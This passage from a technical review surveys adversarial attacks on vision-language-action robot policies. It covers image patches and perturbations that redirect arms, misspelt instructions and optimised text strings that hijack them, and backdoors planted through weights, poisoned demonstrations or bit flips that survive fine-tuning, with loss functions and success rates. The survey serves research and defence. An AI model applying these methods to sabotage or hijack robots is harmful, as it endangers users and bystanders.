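| LangForce (flow matching) | 77.6% | 81.6% | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| FAST (tokens) | 8.8% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 51.6% |
| OFT (direct prediction) | 24.0% | 79.6% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
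| Average | 43.2% | 75.9% | 46.2% | 50.6% |

The average rose on the arrangements used for optimisation, from 46.9% to 85.2% for full-image perturbations and from 46.6% to 53.5% for patches. Random noise almost never led to the attacker's task, so the attacks did redirect the robot.

The large improvement is limited to full-image perturbations, which are much harder to deliver than patches. For patches, the average gain in new arrangements is 4.4 points, and patches against OFT did slightly worse with TRACO. The averages cover only five task pairs per policy, so a gain this small is weak evidence. With fixed targets, patches did about as well as full-image perturbations, though on different task pairs, so it isn't obvious why patches benefit so much less from TRACO.

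Tests on PI added the two parts of TRACO one at a time. With full-image perturbations, the robot completed the attacker's task in 35.2% of episodes in new arrangements when the targets stayed fixed. Refreshing the targets at randomly chosen states raised this to 54.8%, and choosing the states by progress raised it to 79.6%. For patches, the corresponding rates were 49.6%, 62.4% and 67.2%. Progress-based selection was not tested with fixed targets, so its effect alone is unclear.

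Selection also made the optimisation steadier. The robot got further into the attacker's task than in the previous round 61.6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for random selection, and got less far 7.7% of the time, compared with 21.9%.

Correcting a policy in the states it reaches is an established idea in imitation learning. The best-known method, DAgger, keeps examples from all earlier rounds. When Ye and colleagues did the same, without progress-based selection, success fell from 54.8% to 30%. They suspect that many older states no longer occur under the current perturbation.

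Closed-loop optimisation took about 89 minutes per task on one data-centre graphics card, compared with 396 minutes using fixed recordings. It requires the policy's weights and around 50 trial runs per task, so the attacker needs a simulator or a similar robot. The policy must also be able to do the attacker's task, including from the awkward positions that the attack creates, because otherwise its outputs make poor targets.

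### Reasoning policies, new wording and a real arm

Matching movements had a success rate of only 5.5% in TRAP's comparison, but the same approach redirected the LIBERO policies in more than 40% of episodes. It may therefore be weak only against policies that produce a plan first. It also did poorly when Ye and colleagues attacked InstructVLA with patches, leading to the attacker's task in 9.6% of episodes in new arrangements. Closed-loop optimisation didn't improve that rate (7.2%). It raised TRAP's rate from 44% to 53.6%, but with 125 episodes per figure, the difference could be chance.

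Rewording the user's instruction weakens attacks on some policies much more than on others. It left TRACO's full-image success unchanged at 76%, but on InstructVLA it cut the success of TRAP with closed-loop optimisation from 53.6% to 17.2%. Huang and colleagues had seen the same contrast between InstructVLA and MolmoAct, and they suspect that a plan written in words is more sensitive to the wording of the instruction. They also found it hard to make one patch that redirects the robot under many different instructions about the objects in the scene. FreezeVLA's attack does work across many instructions, but freezing the robot requires only one output.

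Redirection also transferred poorly. MolmoAct completed the attacker's task in 48% of episodes with a patch made for the same version, but in only 18% with a patch made for a version with different fine-tuning.

Ye and colleagues tested printed patches on an SO-101 arm controlled by GR00T. The user asked for a toy bee, but the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a watch instead. The robot picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials with the TRACO patch and in 4 of 15 with a patch made from fixed targets. If the two patches were equally effective, a gap at least this large would occur in about a quarter of such experiments.

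### Jailbreak methods for robot instructions

The best-known attacks on language models change the text. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used an optimisation method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find character strings that made chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. Eliot Jones and colleagues applied the same method to OpenVLA in June 2025. According to Puthumanaillam and colleagues, the attacker adds the string to the instruction once, before the episode starts, and the robot then keeps producing a chosen low-level action for many steps, even as the camera images change.

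The lesson from language models therefore applies only partly to robots. The same kind of search gives an attacker lasting control over OpenVLA's actions, which takes the robot off its task but doesn't necessarily make it complete another. Zou's method steers a chatbot towards an agreeable opening and the chatbot then writes the rest of the answer, but a robot forced to repeat one movement doesn't go on to carry out the rest of the attacker's task.

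Puthumanaillam and colleagues later redirected robots through text. Their search, like TRACO's a few months afterward, runs the robot with each promising altered instruction and checks what the policy would do in the same states under the attacker's instruction. The altered instruction must stay close to the original and may not mention the attacker's goal. For example, the search may use "put the bowl on the staove" when the attacker wants the bowl on the plate.

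On LIBERO, the robots completed the attacker's task and failed the user's in 82.8% to 97.5% of episodes, depending on the policy. The rate for OpenVLA was 91.8%, and the instructions differed from the originals by only 3.4 characters on average. These rates can't be compared directly with TRACO's because they cover only episodes in which the policy could complete both tasks when asked plainly, and because the search found a new instruction for each starting position, whereas TRACO's perturbations had to work in arrangements they were not optimised for. The main results don't include a comparison with random typing errors, which would show how easily these policies confuse one familiar task with another.

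The misspelt word seems to cause the redirection. When the researchers replaced π0.5's internal values for the pieces of that word with those for the correct spelling, the first movements no longer resembled the attacker's task. Doing the same for ordinary words such as "put" had little effect. This also makes the text attack easier to stop. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one from a list of known tasks cut the attack's success on π0.5 from 95.1% to 7.4%, though it also lost about 6% of the model's normal successes. A robot can't do the same with its camera images, because no short list could cover every scene it might see.

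## Whether camera feedback corrects an attacked robot

An attacked policy may be able to correct its last mistake when it receives a new camera image. But the mistake may also have moved the arm to a position that no demonstrator reached, where the policy's next movement is likely to be wrong too. Theoretical arguments support both outcomes, and in 2026 several groups measured how much feedback helps.

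### Why errors can compound or fade

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studied policies that copy an expert and choose a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered. Over an episode of T steps, such a policy can make up to T²ε mistakes on average. T is squared because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, which may lead to unfamiliar situations where it gets all the remaining steps wrong. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per episode if no mistake led to another, but the bound allows 10.

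The same paper describes when feedback keeps errors from compounding. If an expert who took over after any single wrong action could limit the extra cost to u, the bound becomes uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. With u = 3, it is 0.3 in the same example. However, ε must now be the error rate in the situations the policy reaches, including those its mistakes create. Recordings of good demonstrations contain few of the latter. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, therefore has the expert label the states the policy reaches with the correct action and adds them to the training data.

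These bounds count every action as either right or wrong, which doesn't suit a robot arm, because a continuous movement is almost never exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems with continuous actions in which the error during execution grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. For discrete outputs such as words or chess moves, the growth is at most polynomial.

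The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has an expert whose corrections stabilise it but would destabilise the other. Whichever corrections the learner adopts will amplify errors in one of the systems. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, an ordinary imitation policy drifted further and further off course. Random commands caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, so feedback through a learned policy can be worse than no feedback.

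This theorem applies to policies that respond smoothly and predictably to the current state alone. It doesn't cover diffusion policies, which did better in the simulation. Executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. Training on sufficiently varied demonstrations also avoids the problem. π0 generates chunks from random noise and learned from varied data, so the theorem doesn't imply exponential error growth for it.

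In the earlier bound on redirection attacks, the outcome depends on α, the growth factor for errors at each step. If α is above 1, early errors can grow. If α is 0.9, an error of 1 centimetre shrinks to less than 1.4 millimetres over 19 steps. Neither theory gives the value of α for a real policy under attack.

### Drift between two pictures

Within an action chunk, the policy receives no new picture and can't correct anything. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SILENT DRIFT*, worked out how far the arm can stray in that time. Many policies output relative movements, so each action u is added to the current position x:

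x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t)

If an attack adds an offset δᵢ to each of the K actions in a chunk, the offsets add up in the same way as the movements:

E = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K ≈ K·δ

The approximation holds if the offsets point in roughly the same direction and have an average size of δ. If each of OpenVLA-OFT's eight actions is off by 2 millimetres in the same direction, the arm is 16 millimetres off before the next picture. Offsets in random directions would partly cancel and typically add up to 2·√8 ≈ 5.7 millimetres.

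Xu, Shang and colleagues give the example of a 1-millimetre offset per action, which adds up to 5 centimetres over a chunk of 50 actions. π0 runs at most 25 of its 50 predicted actions before taking a new picture, so the same offset would add up to at most 2.5 centimetres.

New pictures limit the drift only if the policy uses them to correct it. Suppose the policy receives a picture after every action and removes half of the existing drift, while the attack adds 2 millimetres with each action. The drift d settles where d = d/2 + 2, at 4 millimetres. A patch that stays in view also corrupts the new pictures, so the policy may not correct the drift at all.

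Averaging the predictions of overlapping chunks has a similar limit. It reduces a 2-millimetre error in one of eight predictions to 0.25 millimetres, but it doesn't reduce the error if all eight are off by 2 millimetres in the same direction.

Small errors also add up without an attacker. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionCodec2*, converted recorded LIBERO demonstrations into tokens and back with FAST, the method π0-FAST uses, and replayed the results without camera feedback. Each action was accurate to within 1 millimetre, but the arm drifted by about 40 millimetres per episode. Even so, 90% of the replays succeeded, presumably because drift matters less in free space than close to an object.

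### A backdoor that makes the arm miss

Xu, Shang and colleagues built a backdoor that uses this kind of drift and planted it in π0 and in VLA-Adapter, a smaller policy with 0.5 billion parameters. They altered one of the 50 demonstrations for each LIBERO task, a poisoning rate of 2%. In the altered demonstrations, a small red dot appears in the image once the gripper is within 15 centimetres of the target object, and the recorded movements then drift from the correct path.

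The backdoor lowered clean success by about one point, to 95.3% for VLA-Adapter and 92.4% for π0. When the dot appeared, the relative attack success rates were 93.2% and 92.7%, so each policy completed about 7% of the triggered episodes. These rates measure the drop in task success, not whether the arm followed the planned drift.

They also don't show that the gap between pictures caused the failures. If the dot stays in view, each new picture activates the backdoor again, so the arm would keep drifting even if the policy replanned often. A comparison of chunk sizes provides better evidence. The attack was substantially weaker when the policy executed one action at a time than when it executed four, and the effect levelled off for larger chunks, as one would expect once the drift is large enough to miss the object. However, policies with different chunk sizes may also differ in how well they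 learned the backdoor.

Two other tests fit the idea that the total drift matters. A constant offset from the start did about as much damage as a gradually increasing one. The attack was much less effective when the dot appeared only 5 centimetres from the object, which Xu, Shang and colleagues attribute to the few movements left. They ran all these tests in a simulator, where software can add the dot at the right moment. A real attacker would have to make the dot appear while the gripper approaches the object.

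### Whether an error keeps its size

Adding up the offsets assumes that an error neither grows nor shrinks once it has occurred. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this on twelve simulated tasks, with diffusion policies and the VLA policy GR00T N1.5. At many points in each task, Goyal changed one action by about as much as the policy's typical prediction error and compared the resulting path with the undisturbed one. If d(j) is the distance between the two after j steps, the growth rate λ comes from fitting

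log d(j) ≈ a + λ·j

A positive λ means the paths move apart. On a simple lifting task, the median λ over eight steps was 0.09, so the error roughly doubled within one chunk (e^(8 × 0.09) ≈ 2.05).

Goyal counted an error as growing or shrinking only if the fitted rate implied at least a doubling or halving over the measured period and the direction was statistically clear. With no new camera images, errors grew in 40% to 85% of the tested states over eight steps, depending on the task and how Goyal collected the states. Over 24 steps, they grew in only 3% to 31%. They shrank in fewer than 7% of states over either period. Errors grow mostly in the first few steps and then level off, so a longer measurement gives a lower average rate. Some of the early growth may come from the arm still carrying out the altered command.

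When the policy replanned after every action, errors often stopped growing but rarely shrank. They clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 states per task, compared with hundreds where they didn't. In the earlier bound, this means feedback often brings α down to about 1 but seldom below it.

This makes it harder to attribute the damage from an attack to chunks. Executing shorter chunks gives the policy more opportunities to correct an error, but these policies made little use of them. Goyal recommends training policies on disturbed states so that they learn to correct errors. However, the measurements compare paths, not outcomes. A robot can pick up a bowl from many directions, so it may complete the task without returning to its original path. The errors were also small, random and limited to one action, whereas a patch can cause a new error at every step.

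### Measurements inside a chunk

Dong and colleagues show that a policy trained under disturbances can benefit from more frequent feedback. Their system, ActionCodec2, produces the tokens for one action at a time, so a new measurement can influence the next action in the same chunk. They trained two versions with reinforcement learning, one that received measurements after every action and another that received them only at the start of each chunk.

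| Disturbance | What the figures count | Measurements at the start of each chunk | Measurements after every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random loads, damping and friction | Completed tasks | 64.7% | 79.0% |
| Random pushes against the gripper | Successful grasps | 87.2% | 94.0% |
| Moving objects | Successful grasps | 27.6% | 46.2% |

These results don't show that feedback would help against an attacker. During the chunk, the policies received the robot's measured state or the positions of objects, not new camera images. A policy that received the robot's state could compare the arm's actual movement with the commanded one, and command a larger movement if the arm lagged behind. A patch makes the policy issue the wrong command, which the arm then carries out correctly, so this comparison would not reveal the error. Object positions would be more useful, but outside a simulator a robot usually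 has to estimate them from camera images, which the attacker may also have altered.

### Gradual drift while the attack continues

World action models can also drift off course gradually under attack. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, changed every pixel of the camera image slightly, by up to about 8/255, and computed a new perturbation each time the policy replanned. Their attacker doesn't need the model's weights. It tries small changes to the image and keeps those that move the predicted actions furthest from those predicted for the clean image.

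One of the tested models predicts only actions while the robot runs, and the attack cut its success rate on LIBERO from 96.5% to 43.1%. Two others also predict the future scene while the robot runs, and their rates fell from about 98% to 61.5% and 66.1%. Random noise of the same strength reduced those two rates to 71.0% and 75.2%, so optimising the perturbation accounts for only 9 or 10 points of each model's drop of more than 30.

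In an example from the Long suite, the attacked robot began with plausible movements in the right area, but then strayed from the task, knocked over nearby objects and failed to grasp the second object. For each episode, Li, Yang and Wang added up how much the attack changed the predicted actions at each replan. The totals were much larger in episodes that failed than in those that succeeded, which suggests that many failures develop over several action chunks.

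This doesn't show that early errors made later ones worse. The attack continued throughout the episode, so each new chunk could add its own error even if the policy had corrected the previous one. The search also took about 3 to 31 seconds per replan, depending on the model and the number of queries. That delay is workable in the simulator but usually too long for a working robot.

Li, Yang and Wang tested a second version of the attack, meant to change a world action model's actions but not its prediction of the future, which might otherwise be used to check those actions. The two models that predict the future completed 63.0% and 67.0% of episodes, nearly as few as under the original attack. The predictions changed by overlapping amounts in failed and successful episodes, so a normal-looking prediction did not mean that the robot would succeed. However, this version changed the predictions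 only about 7% less, on average, than the original attack did.

### Removing the patch partway through

To measure how much damage remains from earlier errors, researchers have to stop the attack during the episode. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, did this with OpenVLA-OFT and EDPA patches, which disrupt the vision encoder's features. When the patch stayed in view for the whole episode, success on the Long suite fell from 91% to 9%, while with a random patch it was 80%.

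A patch may have little effect at first, so Wu and colleagues timed its removal from when it first clearly influenced the policy's actions. They defined this as two chunks in a row in which the patch's effect on the predicted actions exceeded the 95th percentile of changes caused by random patches. They removed the patch at that point or one, two or five chunks later. Five chunks are 40 actions, or two seconds of movement. The same policy then continued with clean images for the steps left in the episode.

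The comparison depends on restarting the simulation from exactly the same point. LIBERO's standard snapshots leave out some information, including the internal command of the gripper's controller. Omitting the controller's state could change the first action after the restart by 0.148 on the policy's normalised scale. Wu and colleagues saved the missing information and checked that a restored run repeated the original actions and ended with the same result.

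A low recovery rate alone wouldn't prove that the optimised pattern was responsible. Any patch hides part of the scene, and any large error can leave the arm in an awkward position. The researchers therefore included three controls:

- A random patch of the same size in the same place shows the effect of covering part of the image.
- In the deviation-matched control, there is no patch, but the researchers add an error to the actions. It has the same average size as the error caused by the adversarial patch, and its direction changes randomly from chunk to chunk.
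- The fixed-direction control uses errors of the same size but keeps one random direction for the whole episode.

To match the size, they measure ρ, the average absolute change that the patch makes to the numbers in an action. They then choose a random direction u, divide it by its own average absolute value m(u), and add

η = ρ · u / m(u)

For example, if an action had two numbers, with ρ = 0.1 and u = (1, −3), then m(u) would be 2 and the added error would be (0.05, −0.15), which has an average size of 0.1.

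| Further chunks before the attack stops, Long suite | Adversarial patch | Fixed-direction errors | Deviation-matched errors | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

The percentages are the share of episodes that the robot still completed. It completed all of the compared episodes when undisturbed, so the episodes were long enough for the task.

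With camera feedback, the robot completed about nine in ten episodes even after two seconds of ordinary errors. It also completed most episodes after a short exposure to the adversarial patch, but only about a third after five chunks. At that length, the completion rate was 50.7 percentage points lower with the patch than with fixed-direction errors (95% confidence interval about 38 to 62). The rate was lower with the patch on all ten tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with only 69 episodes.

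The pattern on the Goal suite was similar but began later. The robot completed 93.5% of episodes after one further chunk but only 39.3% after five, compared with 85% to 93% for the controls. The patch usually took effect around step 10 on this suite, before the arm had much contact with the scene, whereas the median on the Long suite was step 58.

### Why the patch leaves the robot in worse positions

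The patch caused more consistent errors than a random patch did. On the Long suite, the average cosine similarity between errors at successive chunks was 0.81, compared with 0.37 for a random patch. But consistency alone can't explain the low recovery rate, because the fixed-direction errors were even more consistent and did far less harm.

Wu and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is that the controls match the average size of the error but not which parts of the action it affects. A random direction spreads the error over movement, rotation and gripper, while an optimised patch may concentrate it where it matters most, such as the gripper, which π0 closed too early under DRIFT. A control that also matched the size of the error in each number in the action would test this explanation.

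Long chunks do not fully explain this either. The original OpenVLA takes a new picture before every action, yet it completed only 3% of episodes after the equivalent of five further chunks, compared with 42.4% after a random patch. The difference of 39.4 points is large, with a confidence interval from about 24 to 58, although the comparison covers just 33 episodes. Wu and colleagues ran only the random-patch control for this model.

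The failed robots ran out of steps, and no object left the workspace. Wu and colleagues conclude that the robots failed mainly because they were less able to finish in the remaining time, rather than because the scene was irreversibly damaged. It isn't clear whether more time would have helped, because a robot stuck in a repetitive movement also runs out of steps. An experiment with a longer limit would be needed to distinguish slow recovery from none. A real arm could also break something or spill a drink in those two seconds, which no later correction would undo.

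The study covers one family of patches, which software pasted into a fixed position in the simulated images. Both policies are built on the same language model and vision encoders. The results therefore don't show how often π0 would recover, or what would happen if someone removed a printed patch from a real table.

### Recovery when help comes late

A defence may have to work while the patch is still in view. Wu and colleagues tested this with a recovery adapter, a small set of extra weights for OpenVLA-OFT. They collected states that the robot had reached under attack and trained the adapter to take the patched images and produce the actions the original policy chose for the clean images. They then tested it on patches it had not seen in training, switching it on either one or five chunks after the patch took effect and leaving the patch in place.

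Two simpler methods served as comparisons. Image augmentation trains the policy on images with altered colours and brightness. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning pastes patches onto images from normal demonstrations, so its training data includes no states created by an attack.

| Episodes completed with the patch still in view | Long, after 1 chunk | Long, after 5 chunks | Goal, after 1 chunk | Goal, after 5 chunks |
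|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Image augmentation | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

The recovery adapter had no clear advantage over adversarial fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues don't claim one. It was trained in states created by the attack so that the policy would learn to get out of them, but nothing in the results suggests that it did. Both methods may mainly reduce the patch's influence on the next action, which helps less once the arm is already in a bad position. With only 26 test episodes on the Long suite and 28 on the Goal suite, small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

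Waiting longer to switch affected success rates much more than the choice between the two methods did. A delay of four more chunks lowered the adapter's success rate by 27 points on the Long suite and 49 on the Goal suite. The researchers chose the switching times, so the experiment doesn't include the time a detector would need to find the patch. To achieve the better results, a detector would have to respond in about one chunk, or 0.4 seconds.

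## Backdoors planted in model weights that survive later fine-tuning

A user who notices an adversarial patch can remove it from the robot's view. A backdoor in the policy's weights is harder to remove because the user has no reason to look for it until the trigger appears. Most users fine-tune a downloaded policy on demonstrations from their own robot, which changes the weights and may overwrite the backdoor by accident. But fine-tuning doesn't target the backdoor, because these demonstrations don't contain the trigger.

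*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie et al., NeurIPS 2025) reported that its backdoor usually survives fine-tuning, but *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the backdoor's effect. The later paper also introduced INFUSE, a backdoor that survived this fine-tuning.

### Where an attacker can enter

In INFUSE, the attacker publishes a base policy that users download and fine-tune for their own robots. The attacker controls every weight before publication but can't see the users' data or influence the fine-tuning.

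BadVLA assumes an attacker who runs a training service for users who can't afford to train a policy themselves. The attacker can add training examples, change the loss function and choose which parts of the network to train, but can't change the architecture or interfere once the robot is running.

*ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes another route, in which an attacker can publish compromised LoRA weights on an open platform. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a network's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, with about 16.8 million entries, LoRA at rank 8 trains two narrow matrices with about 65,500 entries in total. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) considers an attacker with even less access, who can only add poisoned demonstrations to a shared dataset.

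### Two objectives, trained one after the other

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by mixing clean training examples with triggered ones paired with a wrong action. Zhou, Tie and colleagues tried two versions on OpenVLA as baselines. One paired the trigger with a random action, and the other used UADA's loss to push the action as far as possible from the correct one whenever the trigger was present. Neither policy completed an episode, even without the trigger, so any user would have discarded them.

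Chen, Long and colleagues attribute such failures to gradient interference. The clean and triggered images look almost the same, but training requires very different actions for them, so their gradients partly oppose each other. They argue that the clean gradients then overpower the backdoor gradients. This could explain why a policy ignores the trigger, but not why it would also fail on clean images.

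Ordinary poisoning sometimes works. The red-dot backdoor by Xu, Shang and colleagues worked on π0 and barely affected the model's clean success rate. It may have worked because its wrong movements followed a consistent pattern that the network could learn, unlike random actions.

BadVLA avoids the conflict by training the two objectives at different times and in different parts of the network. In OpenVLA, the first stage changes only the projector and minimises

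L = mean ‖f(x) − f_ref(x)‖² − α · mean ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here x is a clean image and x′ is the same image with the trigger. The features f come from the network being trained, and f_ref comes from an unchanged copy. The first term keeps the clean features close to their original values, and the second pushes the triggered features away from the clean ones. If α is 1, the clean features are a distance of 0.1 from the originals, and the triggered features are a distance of 2 from the clean ones, the loss is 0.01 − 4 = −3.99. In the experiment, the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98 to 0.21.

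The second stage freezes the projector and trains the rest of the policy on clean demonstrations only. The language model learns to act on the features of clean images, but when the trigger appears, it receives features unlike any it was trained on in this stage. The arm starts normally, then drifts off course and misses the object, although the attacker never specified a wrong movement.

Both stages are necessary. Removing the term that separates the features cut the average attack success rate from 98.8% to 1.2%. Without the term that preserves the clean features, the success rate on clean images averaged 74.2% and was only 38.3% on the Long suite. After the first stage alone, the policy completed no episodes, so the second stage has to repair the policy for clean images.

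### A block, a mug and a stick

Zhou, Tie and colleagues used three triggers: a block of pixels pasted into the image, a red mug and a red stick. Their attack success rate combines the damage from the trigger with the policy's performance on clean inputs:

ASR = (1 − s_trigger / b_trigger) · (s_clean / b_clean)

The s values are the success rates of the backdoored policy and the b values are those of an ordinary policy, and the result can't exceed 100%. With the pixel block, the backdoored policy completed 95.0% of clean Long episodes and none with the trigger. The ordinary policy completed 96.7% with or without the trigger, so the attack success rate is (1 − 0) · (95.0 / 96.7) = 98.2%. The trigger always worked, so the rate is 1.8 points below 100% only because the backdoored policy completed slightly fewer clean episodes than the ordinary one.

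| Trigger | Clean success, Long suite | Success with the trigger, Long suite | Attack success rate, Long suite | Average attack success rate, four suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 95.0% | 0% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Red mug | 96.7% | 0% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Red stick | 93.3% | 5.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

The success rates move in steps of about 1.7 points, which suggests around 60 episodes per suite. Differences of a few points between triggers could therefore be due to chance.

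To test persistence, the team planted the backdoor on one suite and then fine-tuned the policy on each of the others. Before this fine-tuning, the policy completed no episodes on the new suites. Afterwards, it averaged about 91% success on clean episodes, and the attack success rate averaged 93%. They concluded that the backdoor sits in deeper features that new training doesn't overwrite.

### Finding the parts that fine-tuning barely changes

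Zhou, Wei and colleagues got a very different result when they planted BadVLA in an OpenVLA base policy trained on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 other LIBERO tasks. After they fine-tuned the policy on clean data from each of the four usual suites, the attack success rate averaged only 31.7%.

They reasoned that a backdoor would last longer in parts of the network that users hardly change. To find these parts, they fine-tuned a clean base policy on the four suites and on recordings from a real robot, then compared each module before and after using three measures:

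- The mean absolute difference is the average amount by which the module's weights changed.
- The Fisher-normalised difference gives more importance to weights that strongly affect the loss. It multiplies each change by √F, where F is the average squared gradient for that weight. A change of 0.01 counts as 0.02 if F is 4, but only as 0.0001 if F is 0.0001.
- The activation shift measures how much the module's outputs changed for the same inputs. It is 1 minus CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when the outputs keep the same structure.

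INFUSE puts each measure on a logarithmic scale, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and averages the three. It then selects modules, starting with the most stable, until those selected account for a set share of the total Fisher-weighted change.

In OpenVLA-OFT, the weights of the vision encoder, projector and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head, which produces the movements, and the small network that processes the joint readings. This may be because the large modules already provide general features, while the small ones have to adapt to the robot and task. The average change per weight can mislead, because tiny changes to billions of weights may add up to a large effect. Measuring the activation shift partly addresses this problem because it measures the outputs directly.

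To plant the backdoor, the attacker places an object such as a blue mug in simulated scenes and records new demonstrations with the wrong movements. Training then combines the ordinary loss on clean demonstrations with the same loss on the triggered ones:

L = E_clean[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] + λ · E_trigger[ ℓ(f(x′), y*) ]

Here y is the correct action, y* is the attacker's action and λ sets the weight of the backdoor. The loss ℓ is the absolute difference between predicted and desired movements. Only the stable modules change during this training.

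When a user later fine-tunes the policy, no example shows what to do when the mug is present, so nothing directly corrects the wrong response. Incidental changes during fine-tuning could still erase the backdoor, but these changes are small in the stable modules. In a plotted example, fine-tuning partly corrected the arm's path, but it still clearly deviated from the normal path.

### How much survives

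| After clean fine-tuning | Clean success, standard model | Clean success, INFUSE | Success with the trigger, INFUSE | Attack success rate, INFUSE | Attack success rate, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

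SimplerEnv is another robot simulator, and the users' data for that test came from BridgeData V2. The standard OpenVLA model completed 95.4% of LIBERO episodes with the mug in view, so the mug itself doesn't explain the failures. The clean success rate fell by only 1.4 points on OpenVLA, but by about 6 points on π0.5.

The 79.8% attack success rate on the real arm is less impressive than it looks, because the standard policy completed only 29.3% of episodes across three tasks: knocking an object over, covering it with a towel and putting it in a box. With INFUSE, success fell from 28.3% without the trigger to 5.3% with it, or about 23 more failures per 100 episodes. With BadVLA, it fell from 28% to 19%.

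### Location matters, but so does the training objective

The best evidence that a backdoor's location affects its survival is a comparison by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, who planted the backdoor in different parts of OpenVLA. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 95.3% when the backdoor was planted in the stable modules, 42.2% when it was planted in the whole network and 10.8% when it was planted in the modules that change most. A backdoor trained into the whole network can use the stable modules, but it can also depend on weights that the user will later overwrite.

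But the backdoor's location doesn't fully explain BadVLA's weakness. In OpenVLA, its trigger response sits in the projector, which is stable according to INFUSE's measurements. The difference may come from what each attack trains the policy to do. INFUSE trains it to produce wrong movements when the trigger is present. BadVLA only makes the triggered features unfamiliar and relies on the rest of the policy to handle them badly. Fine-tuning changes how the rest of the policy responds. Training both objectives in the same modules would test this explanation.

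BadVLA's own persistence test may have given a different result because of how the model was fine-tuned. Zhou, Tie and colleagues don't say which modules they fine-tuned in that test. If they kept the projector frozen, as in their second stage, the fine-tuning couldn't have overwritten the part of the backdoor stored there.

The language models in *Sleeper Agents* kept their backdoors through safety training, but a robot policy can lose most of a backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning on new tasks, even when no one is trying to remove it. Backdoors in robot policies can also survive fine-tuning, which seems to depend on how and where the attacker plants them.

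### Which kinds of fine-tuning

*Inject Once Survive Later* claims in its abstract that INFUSE survives "arbitrary user fine-tuning", which is broader than its evidence supports. The main text names the simulated users' datasets, but not their fine-tuning method or number of steps. If these users trained the large modules through LoRA and the action head in full, that could explain part of the difference in how much the modules changed. A user who trains every weight for longer might remove more of the backdoor.

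BadVLA's second training stage used LoRA at rank 8 for 30,000 steps on clean data. The backdoor survived, but the attacker had frozen the projector to preserve it. *BadVLA* doesn't give the method or duration of the later fine-tuning on other suites. In the FlowHijack study, the backdoor in π0 was weaker after 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning but still worked. These studies use different policies and different kinds of backdoor, so they don't show how persistence changes with the length of training.

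### Failure or a task of the attacker's choice

BadVLA is untargeted and leaves targeted backdoors to future work. INFUSE trains the policy on actions chosen by the attacker, but its attack success rate only measures how often the user's task fails. A high rate doesn't show that the robot did what the attacker wanted, either before or after fine-tuning. In one real-world example, the robot had to knock over the leftmost bottle. It failed repeatedly when the blue mug was in the scene, but succeeded without the mug.

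An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can apparently achieve more. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports backdoors that make the arm follow a chosen trajectory through grasping, carrying and placing. The experiments cover four policies in LIBERO and include trials on a real robot.

### Simple attempts at removal

Compressing the camera image had little effect on either attack. The strongest JPEG setting lowered INFUSE's attack success rate from 95.3% to 87.5% and BadVLA's from 98.8% to 97.7%. Compression had worked much better against DRIFT's patch, but a trigger object such as a mug remains recognizable in a compressed image.

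Zhou, Wei and colleagues also reset up to 20% of the policy's modules to try to remove the backdoor, but INFUSE's attack success rate fell only to 90.4%. They suggest that users could look for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. But they also measured very little change in the vision encoder and language model of a clean policy, so this sign might not distinguish a backdoored policy from a clean one. TrustVLA, a later defence against both attacks, works while the robot runs.

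An attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor after fine-tuning, in which case it doesn't need to survive that step. *FlipVLA* (2026) plants one by flipping a limited number of bits in the stored weights, without retraining. Its attack success rates on OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 were between 90.22% and 100%, and clean success fell by at most 1.5 points.

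## Backdoors planted through poisoned demonstrations

In *BadVLA* and INFUSE, the attacker trains the policy before anyone else uses it. An attacker who can only contribute demonstrations to a shared dataset has less control, because someone else chooses the model, loss function and length of training. But VLA policies learn by imitating demonstrations, so poisoned demonstrations can teach the robot a complete task of the attacker's choice, which neither *BadVLA* nor INFUSE showed.

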